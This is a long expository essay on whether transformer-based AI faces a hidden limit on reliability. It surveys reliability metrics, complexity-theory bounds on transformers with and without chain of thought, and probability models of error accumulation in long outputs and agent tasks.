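# Is there a hidden limit on the reliability of transformer-based AI that would stop it from discovering new knowledge at scale?

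## The hypothesis and what would count for or against it

Nearly all leading AI models are transformers, a type of neural network. The hypothesis is that something in this design, or in deep learning generally, limits how reliable, robust and self-correcting such systems can become. This would also limit how much new knowledge they can produce without people checking every step. New knowledge here means true, previously unknown results that others can confirm and use.

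In March 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, to imagine that large language models, which are transformers trained on text, had created little economic value by 2030, and to say why. Sutskever thought this unlikely but guessed that the reason would be reliability: "you still have to look over the answers and double-check everything." Sutskever was talking about the economy, but the same concern applies to research. If a mathematician needs a week to find out whether an AI-written argument holds, the number of trustworthy results can grow only as fast as the time mathematicians have for checking.

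### From tokens to agents

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw information from other positions, and a further calculation then updates each position's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the last position into a probability for each possible next token. Developers train the model by hiding the next word of a text fragment, having the model predict it, and adjusting all these calculations to reduce its errors. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* describes this procedure for lay readers.

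To produce a whole text, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the entire stack again. This is autoregressive generation. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, writes the probability of an output y₁, …, y_L, given a prompt X, as a product:

Q(y₁, …, y_L | X) = Q(y₁ | X) × Q(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × Q(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1}, X)

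Whatever the model has already written, right or wrong, is therefore input to everything that follows.

A transformer's fixed stack of layers limits how much computation can go into any single token. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a transformer computes each token in one shallow pass, and without written intermediate steps its accuracy cannot exceed a ceiling set by the task. A model can exceed this ceiling with a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that it writes out before its answer and can read back. A thousand tokens of reasoning give the model a thousand passes, each of which can use the earlier results. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that any accuracy above the ceiling depends entirely on the content of the chain. However, a long chain gives the model many chances to make a mistake.

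Developers then train models further by reinforcement learning. Sutskever described the simplest form in a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). The model receives a problem, takes perhaps hundreds of thousands of actions or thoughts, and produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that one score is the training signal for every action. The method needs a dependable grader, so it suits checkable tasks, whose results someone can test quickly and accurately, such as writing a formal proof or writing code to pass existing tests.

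Much current research concerns agents. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes an agent as a model that makes the decisions, tools that act on an outside environment, and a harness, the software that runs the two together. Many agents also use a verifier, which is anything that tests an answer independently of the model that wrote it, such as a test suite or a second model. The strictest kind is a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules.

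### A model that succeeds six times in ten

A model that solves a problem in 6 of 10 runs is capable of solving it, but its reliability, meaning how consistently it succeeds, is only 60%. Engineers ask for more than a percentage before they call a system reliable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions.

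Two measures separate capability from reliability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. With five independent attempts, the 60% model scores 99% on pass@5 and 8% on pass^5. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for work that requires consistency, and linked pass@k to the discovery of solutions where good verification exists. That link is central to the hypothesis. If a proof checker can test the 60% model's answers, the four failures in ten waste only computing time. Without a checker, somebody has to read all ten answers to find the six correct ones.

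An average over many problems is harder to interpret. A score of 60% could mean that the model solves every problem six times in ten, or that it always solves 60% of the problems and never the rest. Retries help only in the first case. Real systems show a mix of the two. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early *τ-bench* result in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks but succeeded in eight out of eight attempts only 25% of the time. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

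Robustness means keeping performance when the input is reworded, unfamiliar or chosen by an adversary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure one part of it in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by dividing accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals. If our model's six successes fell to three after a harmless rewording, its ratio would be 0.5. Self-correction means finding and repairing one's own errors without being told they are there. The 60% model would show it by finding and fixing, say, two of its four wrong answers before submitting them. In the second interview with Patel, Sutskever described a model failing at an easier task, repairing a bug that the user has already pointed out. The model apologises and introduces another bug, and when told about that one, it brings back the first.

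A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon can be much shorter at 80% than at 50%, so the success rate matters as much as the length.

### Three readings of the hypothesis

"A limit on reliability" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one need not touch the others.

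On the impossibility reading, a transformer cannot do some of the reasoning that research needs, whatever its size or training. If this were true, we would expect a family of problems on which transformers' success rate collapses as the problems grow. Retries would not prevent the collapse, and larger models would only move it to larger problems, but a different architecture with the same data and computing power would avoid it. Binghui Peng, who has proved limits of this general kind, told Quanta Magazine that a larger model can solve much harder problems, but that it struggles again when the problems are scaled up too. A transformer that solved the supposedly unreachable problems at every size research calls for would refute this reading.

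One strong version of the hypothesis, that transformers can only interpolate by recombining patterns from their training data, has already failed. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports a task on which interpolation provably scores 0% and a standard two-layer transformer reached up to 100%. This shows that the architecture can do more than interpolate, but not whether any commercial model does. The computer-checked proofs of new theorems that AI systems wrote in 2026 are stronger evidence against any version in which transformer-based AI cannot make discoveries at all.

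The most sweeping impossibility claims apply to more than transformers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any list of models a computer could enumerate, there is a function that every model on the list gets wrong on at least one input. The proof is explicitly independent of architecture, so it cannot show that transformers are worse placed than other programs. Mohsin and colleagues also point to questions users really ask that no general method can answer, such as whether a given loop will ever terminate. But termination can be proved or disproved for many particular loops, and a researcher usually needs an answer for one of those.

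The error-floor reading allows that a transformer can do every kind of reasoning required, and holds that its error rate stops falling at a level too high for unsupervised research. One can test this by fitting a curve. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, did so for 26 models that answer questions about images, with language components of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They modelled the share of wrong answers as

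L(N, R) = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β

where N is the size of the language component and R the number of tokens that represent the image. As N and R grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and only the floor, e∞, remains. In 33% of the fits for reasoning tasks and 20% of those for perception tasks, the fitted floor was at least 0.20, which means one answer in five wrong at unlimited scale. In 53% and 72% respectively it was 0.01 or less. Most of the curves thus head towards almost no error, and a minority get stuck. The floors are extrapolations from fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions, so they illustrate the method better than they settle the matter.

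The task itself can also cause an error floor. Majumdar defines a ceiling on reliability as the share of uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. This share is one for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code, but it is below one for an ambiguous request, and no system of any design can resolve the rest. Evidence for the error-floor reading would therefore have to be a plateau that persists across several generations of larger and better-trained models, on tasks with complete information and correct answer keys. Error rates that kept falling past the level that research needs would refute it. That level depends on the length of the work. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system with a 1% error rate per step should fail after about a hundred steps if every step has to be right.

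On the cost reading, reliability has no fixed limit and keeps improving, but each gain becomes too expensive. People who hold this view usually cite Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work. He told Patel in October 2025 that reliability is a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and each further nine takes the same again. Taken literally, this is a milder claim than the cost reading, because progress would be slow but the work needed for each nine would not become prohibitive.

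Whether each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of resources depends on how it is achieved. Suppose the only method is to make the model larger. In the formula of Zhao and colleagues, cutting the size-dependent part of the error tenfold requires multiplying the model's size, N, by 10^(1/α). They report a median α of 0.59 for one family of models and 0.19 for another, so size would have to increase about 50-fold in the first family and about 180,000-fold in the second. Each further nine would require the same multiplication again, so resources would place a real limit on reliability.

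Meyerson and colleagues raise reliability by voting, sampling answers until one leads by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and a single wrong answer has the rest, the right one wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k). By their formulas, the model that succeeds six times in ten needs on average about 25 runs to reach 90% reliability, 60 to reach 99% and 90 to reach 99.9%. Each additional nine takes roughly thirty more runs, which fits Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the right answer is the most likely one. If a wrong answer is more likely, raising k makes voting more likely to select it.

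If the cost reading were true, reliability would keep rising with spending, but each additional nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) would cost more than the last, until human checking was cheaper. Steady or falling prices per nine on tasks that resemble research would refute this reading. Over a short range of model sizes, an error rate that falls slowly looks much like one that levels off at a floor, so a single set of measurements will often fit both the cost reading and the error-floor reading.

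### Why a limit could stay hidden

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, are bad at showing rare failures. A model that errs once in a thousand questions has a 74% chance of a perfect score on a test of 300. Developers also tend to abandon a benchmark once scores level off at around 90–95%, blaming the remaining errors on faulty answer keys and moving to a harder test, according to Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. They cleaned up samples from fifteen such benchmarks and found that faulty questions explained more than half of the apparent failures on most of them. But models still failed some valid questions. On most of the cleaned tests, no model available in January 2025 scored 100%, although the questions included primary-school arithmetic.

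The same faults can make a limit appear where none exists. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy was markedly higher on the 26 tasks than on the full set. A curve fitted to the full set would have shown an error floor caused partly by mistakes in the test.

People also repair errors before anyone counts them. Programmers review what a coding assistant writes and fix or discard the bad parts. Rabanser and colleagues credit this review for the wide adoption of such assistants despite their imperfect reliability. Figures on adoption or output are therefore weak evidence of how the same model would do alone. Verifiers also hide errors. When a system makes a hundred attempts at a theorem and a proof checker accepts one, the public sees only the correct proof. The proof is a real discovery,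 but it is a poor guide to the system's error rate on questions that no proof checker can settle.

### Architecture, training or the whole system

A limit could lie in the architecture, the training method, or the complete system with its tools and verifiers, and each would need a different remedy. An architectural limit follows from the design of the transformer, specifically attention and the fixed stack of layers. The theorems in *Ceiling of a Task* are claims of this type, because they hold for every transformer regardless of its training. An experiment could look for such a limit by training different architectures on the same data in the same way and comparing them.

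Sutskever's later diagnosis concerns learning. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and suggested that companies, perhaps inadvertently, choose reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble the tests on which they want good scores. He compared the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, but has a less successful career than a student who practises for 100 hours. This account does not depend on attention or the number of layers. Sutskever also thinks the problem can be solved, because people already learn more robustly. If he is right, it is a limit only of present methods.

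A system can be far more reliable than the model inside it. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and single models go wrong within a few hundred steps. The researchers used separate calls to the model for each move, discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted a move once it led every alternative by three votes. The system finished without an error. But the prompt contained the full strategy, and the researchers had divided the task into steps in advance. Scientists seldom get such help, and working out the steps is much of the job in open research.

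A system can also be less reliable than its parts. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The work goes wrong although no component has failed by itself. They also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Voting doesn't correct a misconception that every copy of a model shares, because the copies will all agree on it. Meyerson and colleagues saw a small sign of this problem even in their puzzle, where most moves needed only a few votes but one took 18 rounds.

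## Proofs about what a transformer can compute

If the transformer's design limits what it can do, a mathematician should be able to prove it without training a model. Since 2019, theorists have proved several such limits. Nearly all apply to a model that must answer in a single pass through its layers, so their importance depends on whether that restriction matters in practice.

### Why a single pass is shallow

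Suppose a transformer has 80 layers. Within a layer, all positions update at the same time, using only numbers from the layer below. A calculation in which each step needs the previous result therefore gets 80 rounds before the model has to produce a token. This is true whether the prompt has ten tokens or a hundred thousand, because a longer prompt only adds parallel work within each round.

Theorists study this with circuits, networks of simple gates through which signals pass once, from input to output. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. A problem is in the class TC0 if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length n, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or majority (which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1), and all but NOT can take any number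 of inputs. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC0.

TC0 includes counting, sorting and multiplication. By a standard textbook result, addition is even in AC0, although a carry can pass from the last digit all the way to the first. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on, and a circuit can check all those conditions at once. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless lists multi-digit addition among the things a fixed-depth transformer cannot do in one pass. A task that people do step by step may have a parallel shortcut, as addition does, and the limits apply only to tasks that have none.

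*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves the central theorem, that everything a transformer computes in one pass lies in TC0. The proof assumes that for a prompt of n tokens, each number inside the model has on the order of log n bits, which is enough to store a position in the prompt but not the prompt itself. Attention then computes weighted averages of short numbers, which a few layers of majority gates can do. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, the whole circuit has fixed depth.

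Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number, however long the prompt is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that with a fixed number of bits, the upper bound on what a transformer can compute drops to AC0. This rules out something as simple as parity (whether a string contains an even number of 1s) for long enough inputs.

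The TC0 bound comes more from the transformer's parallelism than from attention. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Parallelism also makes it practical to train transformers on enormous amounts of text, so an architecture that escaped the bound might be much harder to train at scale.

### Where the pass runs out

Li and colleagues use a mathematical version of the problem of tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups as the cups are repeatedly rearranged. The task is to compose a list of permutations of five objects. It is among the hardest problems in NC1, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the cups through arbitrarily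 long lists of moves in one pass. Five is the smallest number of cups for which this is true, because the problem with four or fewer can be solved within TC0.

An 80-layer model that handled one move per layer could handle only 80 moves. A better method merges moves in pairs. The first round combines moves 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, moves 3 and 4 into another, and so on, and the next round merges the results. Eight moves need three rounds, a thousand need ten and a million need twenty. Even if each round took four layers, 80 layers would be enough for a million moves. The theorem still holds, so a model of fixed depth eventually fails, but on this problem it might not fail until the input is longer than almost any prompt.

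Training does not necessarily find such a method. Li and colleagues trained transformers on permutations and two other tasks thought to be inherently serial. Models that had to answer directly either needed very many layers or never learned the task. Models that wrote out intermediate steps solved it once they had more than a few layers.

### Limits that rest on no conjecture

The cup argument depends on an unproved belief about TC0 and NC1. A few limits don't depend on it, and the earliest are in Hahn (2019), *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. Hahn considered hard attention, in which each attention head (one of several attention mechanisms working side by side in a layer) attends only to the position with the highest score. A transformer with hard attention cannot compute parity or check whether brackets match. The proof fixes a small fraction of the input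 symbols so that every head attends to them. The output then depends on only a bounded number of the remaining symbols, however long the input is. Flipping a symbol that doesn't affect the output still changes the correct answer, so the transformer must get some inputs wrong.

Commercial models use soft attention, which averages over all positions with different weights. Hahn proved a weaker result for these models. Changing one symbol out of n changes the final numbers by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, so on long inputs the model's predictions about parity become barely more confident than chance. The model can still favour the right answer by a tiny margin. Hahn also explained that a stronger theorem is hard to get because a proof that soft attention cannot evaluate logical formulas perfectly would settle whether TC0 and NC1 are equal. These first limits turned out to have little practical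 importance. According to *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024), later researchers found transformers that handle such functions reliably at all realistic lengths.

Peng and colleagues wanted an impossible task closer to what people use language models for, and chose the composition of two functions. The model is given a list of everyone's mother, then a list of everyone's profession, and has to name the profession of John's mother. Finding a grandparent in a family tree has the same structure. With a single layer, the position that holds "John" has to collect information from the list of professions before it has the information that his mother is Helen, so it would have to collect enough to answer for every possible mother.

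How much can it carry? If the layer has H heads, each returning d numbers and a normalising sum at p bits apiece, the answer is H(d+1)p bits. Describing an arbitrary table of n entries, each with n possible values, takes n log₂ n bits. Peng and colleagues proved that if H(d+1)p is smaller than n log₂ n, the layer must make mistakes. With a shortfall of R bits, its error rate over random tables and questions is at least

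R / (3n log₂ n)

A layer with 96 heads that each return 128 numbers of 16 bits can carry 198,144 bits, which is too few once there are more than about 14,000 people. With 20,000 people, the layer must get at least one question in ten wrong. Adding a second layer solves the problem, because the first can bring "Helen" to John's position and the second can look up Helen's profession.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. Their task chains L functions together, with the longest table at the start of the prompt and the query at the end. In the models behind chatbots, a position can read only what comes before it, so the model processes the long tables without knowing which entries it will need. A transformer with L layers fails whenever

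Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

but one with L+1 layers succeeds with a very small width. This was the first limit on multi-layer models of this kind that assumed no conjecture.

The theorem shows that the necessary width grows as a power of the prompt length when the number of layers is fixed, but it applies only to prompts far longer than any user could type. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so even if Hdp were only 10, the prompt would need at least 10^256 tokens. Chen and colleagues also prove that a transformer with one layer solves the same task if it may write down L intermediate results, so Quanta Magazine overstated the result when it wrote that some compositional problems "will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs".

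*Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar one-layer bound on composition for state-space models, a rival design that reads a sequence in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size.

### What changes when the model can write

A model that is allowed to write out its intermediate steps can record the arrangement of the cups after each move. It can then compute each new token from only the last arrangement and the next move, which a shallow network can do.

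*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard formal model of a computer, by writing t tokens. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. The transformer has no tape, so each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To read the current cell, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol written then.

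How much power a transformer gains depends on how many steps it writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight at best. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed set of internal states, so it can track the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Li and colleagues proved a similar result for transformers with fixed-precision numbers, showing that T written steps are enough to imitate any circuit of T gates. With no cap on the number of steps, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

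This is a strong reply to the impossibility reading, because the limits above apply to one pass and current systems write thousands of tokens before they answer. Yuan and colleagues still conclude that chain of thought gives only partial relief. As a sign that discrete reasoning is hard for transformers, they point to low scores on hard mathematics tests early in 2026, including one where the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 23%. But Gemini 3 Pro reasons at length before answering, so a bound on a single pass cannot explain its wrong answers.

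The reply has weak points too. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of attention, a slightly altered normalisation step and hand-chosen weights, and it needs every token to be right. (The next section covers how errors build up over a long chain.) It can also take a great deal of computation, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times will often be impractical. A laptop performs billions of elementary steps in a second, and a transformer that imitated them one by one would have to write billions of tokens. An agent can avoid that by writing and running a program, but only for the parts of its work that it can turn into a program.

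### Whether a model can learn the procedure

A theorem about what some transformer could compute does not show that training will produce that transformer. Haotian Ye, who helped prove one of the early results on chain of thought, gave Quanta Magazine the same warning about real models. The difference between what a transformer could compute and what it learns matters most for length generalisation, the ability to apply a procedure learned on short examples to longer ones. Research problems may well need longer chains of reasoning than any in the training data.

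Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, found a limit that chain of thought does not remove. They analyse an idealised learner that sees every correct chain of thought up to some length and picks a simple transformer that reproduces them all. If the transformer writes with a fixed set of symbols and uses standard ways of encoding positions, problems in TC0 are the only ones where long enough training examples can ensure that it also continues longer chains correctly. The cups problem is outside TC0, assuming that TC0 differs from NC1, so such a model might follow the cups on lists of the length it trained on and go wrong on longer ones.

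The trouble comes from two operations needed to imitate a Turing machine, copying arbitrary text and finding the latest of several entries that look the same. Kraus and colleagues avoid both by changing the notation. They give every item its own label, a "signpost" token, and have the model record changes instead of values. Suppose a variable starts at 0, and the record contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. The model can work out by counting that the value is now 1, without finding the latest entry. With both devices, and a supply of labels that grows with the problem, the idealised learner can master any procedure a Turing machine can carry out. The length of its chain of thought stays roughly proportional to the machine's running time.

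They then trained small transformers of 25 million parameters on inputs of up to 30 symbols and tested them on up to 60. On parity, models using a plain chain of thought failed on the longer inputs, while models that recorded changes succeeded at twice the training length. On permutations of five objects, models using signposts succeeded at up to 1.7 times the training length, and did better still when they also recorded changes. They also tried signposts in prompts for three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using ordinary numbers as labels. Accuracy generally rose, most of all on longer inputs.

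Among the theorems, this one comes closest to supporting the impossibility reading, because it applies to models that write out their reasoning. It still falls short of establishing a limit on discovery, because the learner is idealised and lacks a guarantee only for inputs of unlimited length. A real model reads a limited amount of text, so a limited stock of labels is enough, as Kraus and colleagues point out. Mathematicians use a similar remedy when they number their equations and lemmas. The theorem does make it plausible that a model's procedures extend only modestly beyond its training lengths unless something in the format helps.

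*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) uses this result to make a broader claim about structural generalisation, which Wei defines as the ability to evaluate every expression that a finite set of rules can generate, at any depth of nesting. An example is "either both true and it is not the case that false or false", which is true. Evaluating such expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC1. Kraus and colleagues place the learnable problems inside TC0, so Wei concludes that a pure transformer cannot learn structural generalisation if TC0 and NC1 differ.

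The argument is valid if one accepts the idealised learner, but the definition is demanding. Wei cites findings that recursion in natural language seldom goes deeper than five levels, and that people struggle with clauses embedded three deep in the middle of one another, so people would fail the test too. Wei replies that the rules have no depth limit, so a test of whether someone has learned them should have none either. That is a fair position in linguistics, but a scientist using a model needs it to be right at the depths that occur in practice.

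According to Wei, a trained transformer learns a "mirage" of the rule, which matches the rule over some range and departs from it beyond that. The width of that range matters most for research, but neither paper's theorem gives it. Wei cites one discouraging observation. After researchers gave a language model extra training examples with deeper nesting, it learned to handle nesting only down to the depth of those examples.

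Some ways around the problem keep the transformer. On a test of unfamiliar sentence structures, pure transformers scored 40.6%, while a system in which a network labels the words and a hand-written program then computes the meaning scored 70.8%. Wei objects that the program does the hard half of the task for the network. That is a fair objection if the aim is to find out what networks learn, but using a program is sensible if the aim is to get correct answers. Wei also notes that the theorem does not cover models that loop their internal calculations without writing tokens, though nobody has proved that looping overcomes the limit.

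### Which theorems depend on which conjectures

Some of these theorems are proved outright, including Hahn's result on hard attention, the bounds on composition by Peng and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, and the result that a single pass lies inside TC0. No later discovery can overturn them, but each applies only to simplified models or extremely long inputs. To show that a single pass can't solve a particular problem, the TC0 result also has to be combined with a proof that the problem lies outside TC0, and for most of the interesting problems this is still a conjecture.

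The results about the cups and Wei's nested sentences assume that TC0 differs from NC1. For models with several layers, Peng and colleagues use a different conjecture. They observe that a single pass needs only about log n bits of working memory beyond the input, which places it in a class called L. A related class, NL, allows the same memory plus lucky guesses. If L and NL differ, no transformer can decide in one pass, for inputs of every size, whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. If L differs from P, the same limit applies to drawing every conclusion from a set of rules of the form "if A and B, then C".

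TC0 is contained in NC1, NC1 in L, L in NL, and NL in P. The safest assumption is that TC0 differs from P, because this is true if any two neighbouring classes differ. Merrill and Sabharwal need only this assumption to show that one pass cannot solve systems of linear equations in general. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 differs from P as an open question.

Even if all these conjectures are true, they don't explain why language models did badly at multiplying long numbers. Multiplication lies inside TC0, so the conjectures give no reason why a single pass should fail at it. Peng and colleagues thought their theorem explained much of this failure, but the theorem covers the problem of evaluating any circuit, and multiplication is only one particular case.

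Two further theorems assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). The Exponential Time Hypothesis says that solving 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part conditions, takes exponential time. SETH adds that, for longer conditions, no algorithm is much faster than trying every assignment. Josh Alman and Zhao Song, in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), used SETH to argue that the computing time for attention must grow almost with the square of the text's length, unless the numbers involved are small. Alman and Hantao Yu, in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024), used it to argue that faster architectures cannot find the most similar pair in a large set of documents, which a transformer can do.

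In October 2026 AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and therefore also SETH, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Results that relied on SETH have lost that support, but they may still be true. Alman and Song showed that a fast method for attention would give a fast method for satisfiability, which seemed impossible at the time. Since it is now possible, their argument no longer rules out fast attention, but it doesn't provide a fast method for attention either.

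Losing these two theorems has little effect on the hypothesis of a hidden limit. Both were about speed, and the one by Alman and Yu favoured transformers over their rivals. Without them, one argument that long chains of thought must stay expensive is weaker, so the cost reading has slightly less support.

The refutation is a reason to be slightly less confident that TC0 differs from NC1 and that L differs from NL, though it doesn't settle either question. People believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis for similar reasons, because it fitted what was known and years of effort had failed to refute it.

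### Worst cases and research problems

Most of these theorems concern the worst case. They prove that a given transformer must fail on some input, but not how often such inputs occur. The one-layer bound of Peng and colleagues does give an error rate, but for random tables, which have no structure to exploit, whereas research problems usually have a lot of structure. Peng and colleagues also note that programs can solve very large instances of 3-SAT, a problem that is hard in the worst case, because people spent decades developing methods that suit the instances that arise in practice.

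A transformer may still fail at tasks that the theorems don't rule out. Peng and colleagues call their complexity results "mere warnings" and add that such bounds tend to overestimate what the device they describe can do. Their own proof allows the layer to pack information as efficiently as possible, but real attention packs it crudely, so real models may fail well before they reach the proven limits.

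Worst-case hardness, like the limits proved by Mohsin and colleagues, is not specific to transformers. People prove theorems even though deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every case.

The theorems are more useful as advice about particular tasks. They give good reason to distrust a model that has to track a long sequence of dependent changes and answer immediately, and to let it write out its steps, label them and call a program where one exists. They don't give an error rate for a trained model that uses these aids, so they don't show that the rate has a floor.

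## Mathematical models of error: accumulation and unavoidable mistakes

Other arguments are based on error rates rather than the transformer's design. Some are probability calculations in which small errors accumulate until a long answer is almost certainly wrong. Others are proofs that any language model must give some false answers. All of them depend on assumptions about what a system does when it is wrong or unsure, and critics mostly attack those assumptions.

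### One wrong token

The best-known argument comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, LeCun drew all possible token sequences as a tree in which the correct answers form one small part. Suppose each new token has probability e of leaving that part. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

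P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Even taken literally, the formula allows longer answers as the error rate falls, with no fixed maximum. A model can write about 0.69/e tokens before its chance of being right falls to one half, where e is the error rate per token, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows answers ten times as long. That length is 69 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 690 at 0.1%. To have an even chance of getting 100,000 tokens right, a model would need an error rate of about seven in a million.

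The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token, and that nothing can repair them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether these assumptions describe the systems people run.

LeCun has conceded part of this. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. When LeCun repeated the formula at New York University in September 2025, the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to the trade publication PPC Land.

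The result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose that half of a model's answers concern familiar material and contain no errors, while the other half have an error rate of 2% per token. The average rate is still 1%, but about half of all 1,000-token answers are correct, instead of 0.004%. This is less reassuring for research, since new problems probably belong to the unfamiliar half.

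### Errors that a model can repair

The assumption that errors are permanent fails whenever a model writes down a wrong intermediate result, notices it and corrects it before answering. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track. At each token, a system that is on track goes off with probability e, and a system that is off track gets back on with probability r, the repair rate. If pₙ is the chance of being on track after n tokens, then

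pₙ₊₁ = pₙ(1 − e) + (1 − pₙ)r

After a while this chance stops changing, because as many systems leave the track as return to it. Setting pₙ₊₁ equal to pₙ gives the long-run share of time on track:

p = r/(r + e)

With e at 1% and r at 20%, this is 0.20/0.21, or about 95%. The model reaches that level within a few dozen tokens, after which the length of the answer makes no difference. With r at zero, the model reduces to LeCun's formula.

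Even with repair, the system in this example is off track 5% of the time at any length. If it always got back on track at the next token, it would still be off track about 1% of the time. The two-state model therefore has its own error floor, which a developer can lower only by reducing e.

The two-state model also treats every error as equally repairable. Suppose that one error in a hundred is of a kind the system never detects, such as a misread definition. Those errors accumulate just as LeCun described, only a hundred times more slowly. About 90% of 1,000-token answers would contain none of them, but fewer than one in 10,000 answers of 100,000 tokens would. The argument therefore depends on how many errors a system can detect by itself, which self-correction experiments are meant to measure.

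Majumdar derives a similar exponential decay and argues that it speeds up once the model's input includes its own mistakes. But Majumdar measures distance from the right answer by a standard suited to the task, such as meaning for prose or passing tests for code, so a synonym or paraphrase is not an error. An error counts only if it gives the output a meaning from which the model cannot get back to the right answer. This definition makes the exponential decay much easier to defend, but e is no longer the share of tokens that look wrong, so nobody can measure it by counting those tokens in a transcript.

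### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had compared how often agents completed 170 tasks with how long the tasks took people. Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. If the rate is λ, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

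S(t) = exp(−λt)

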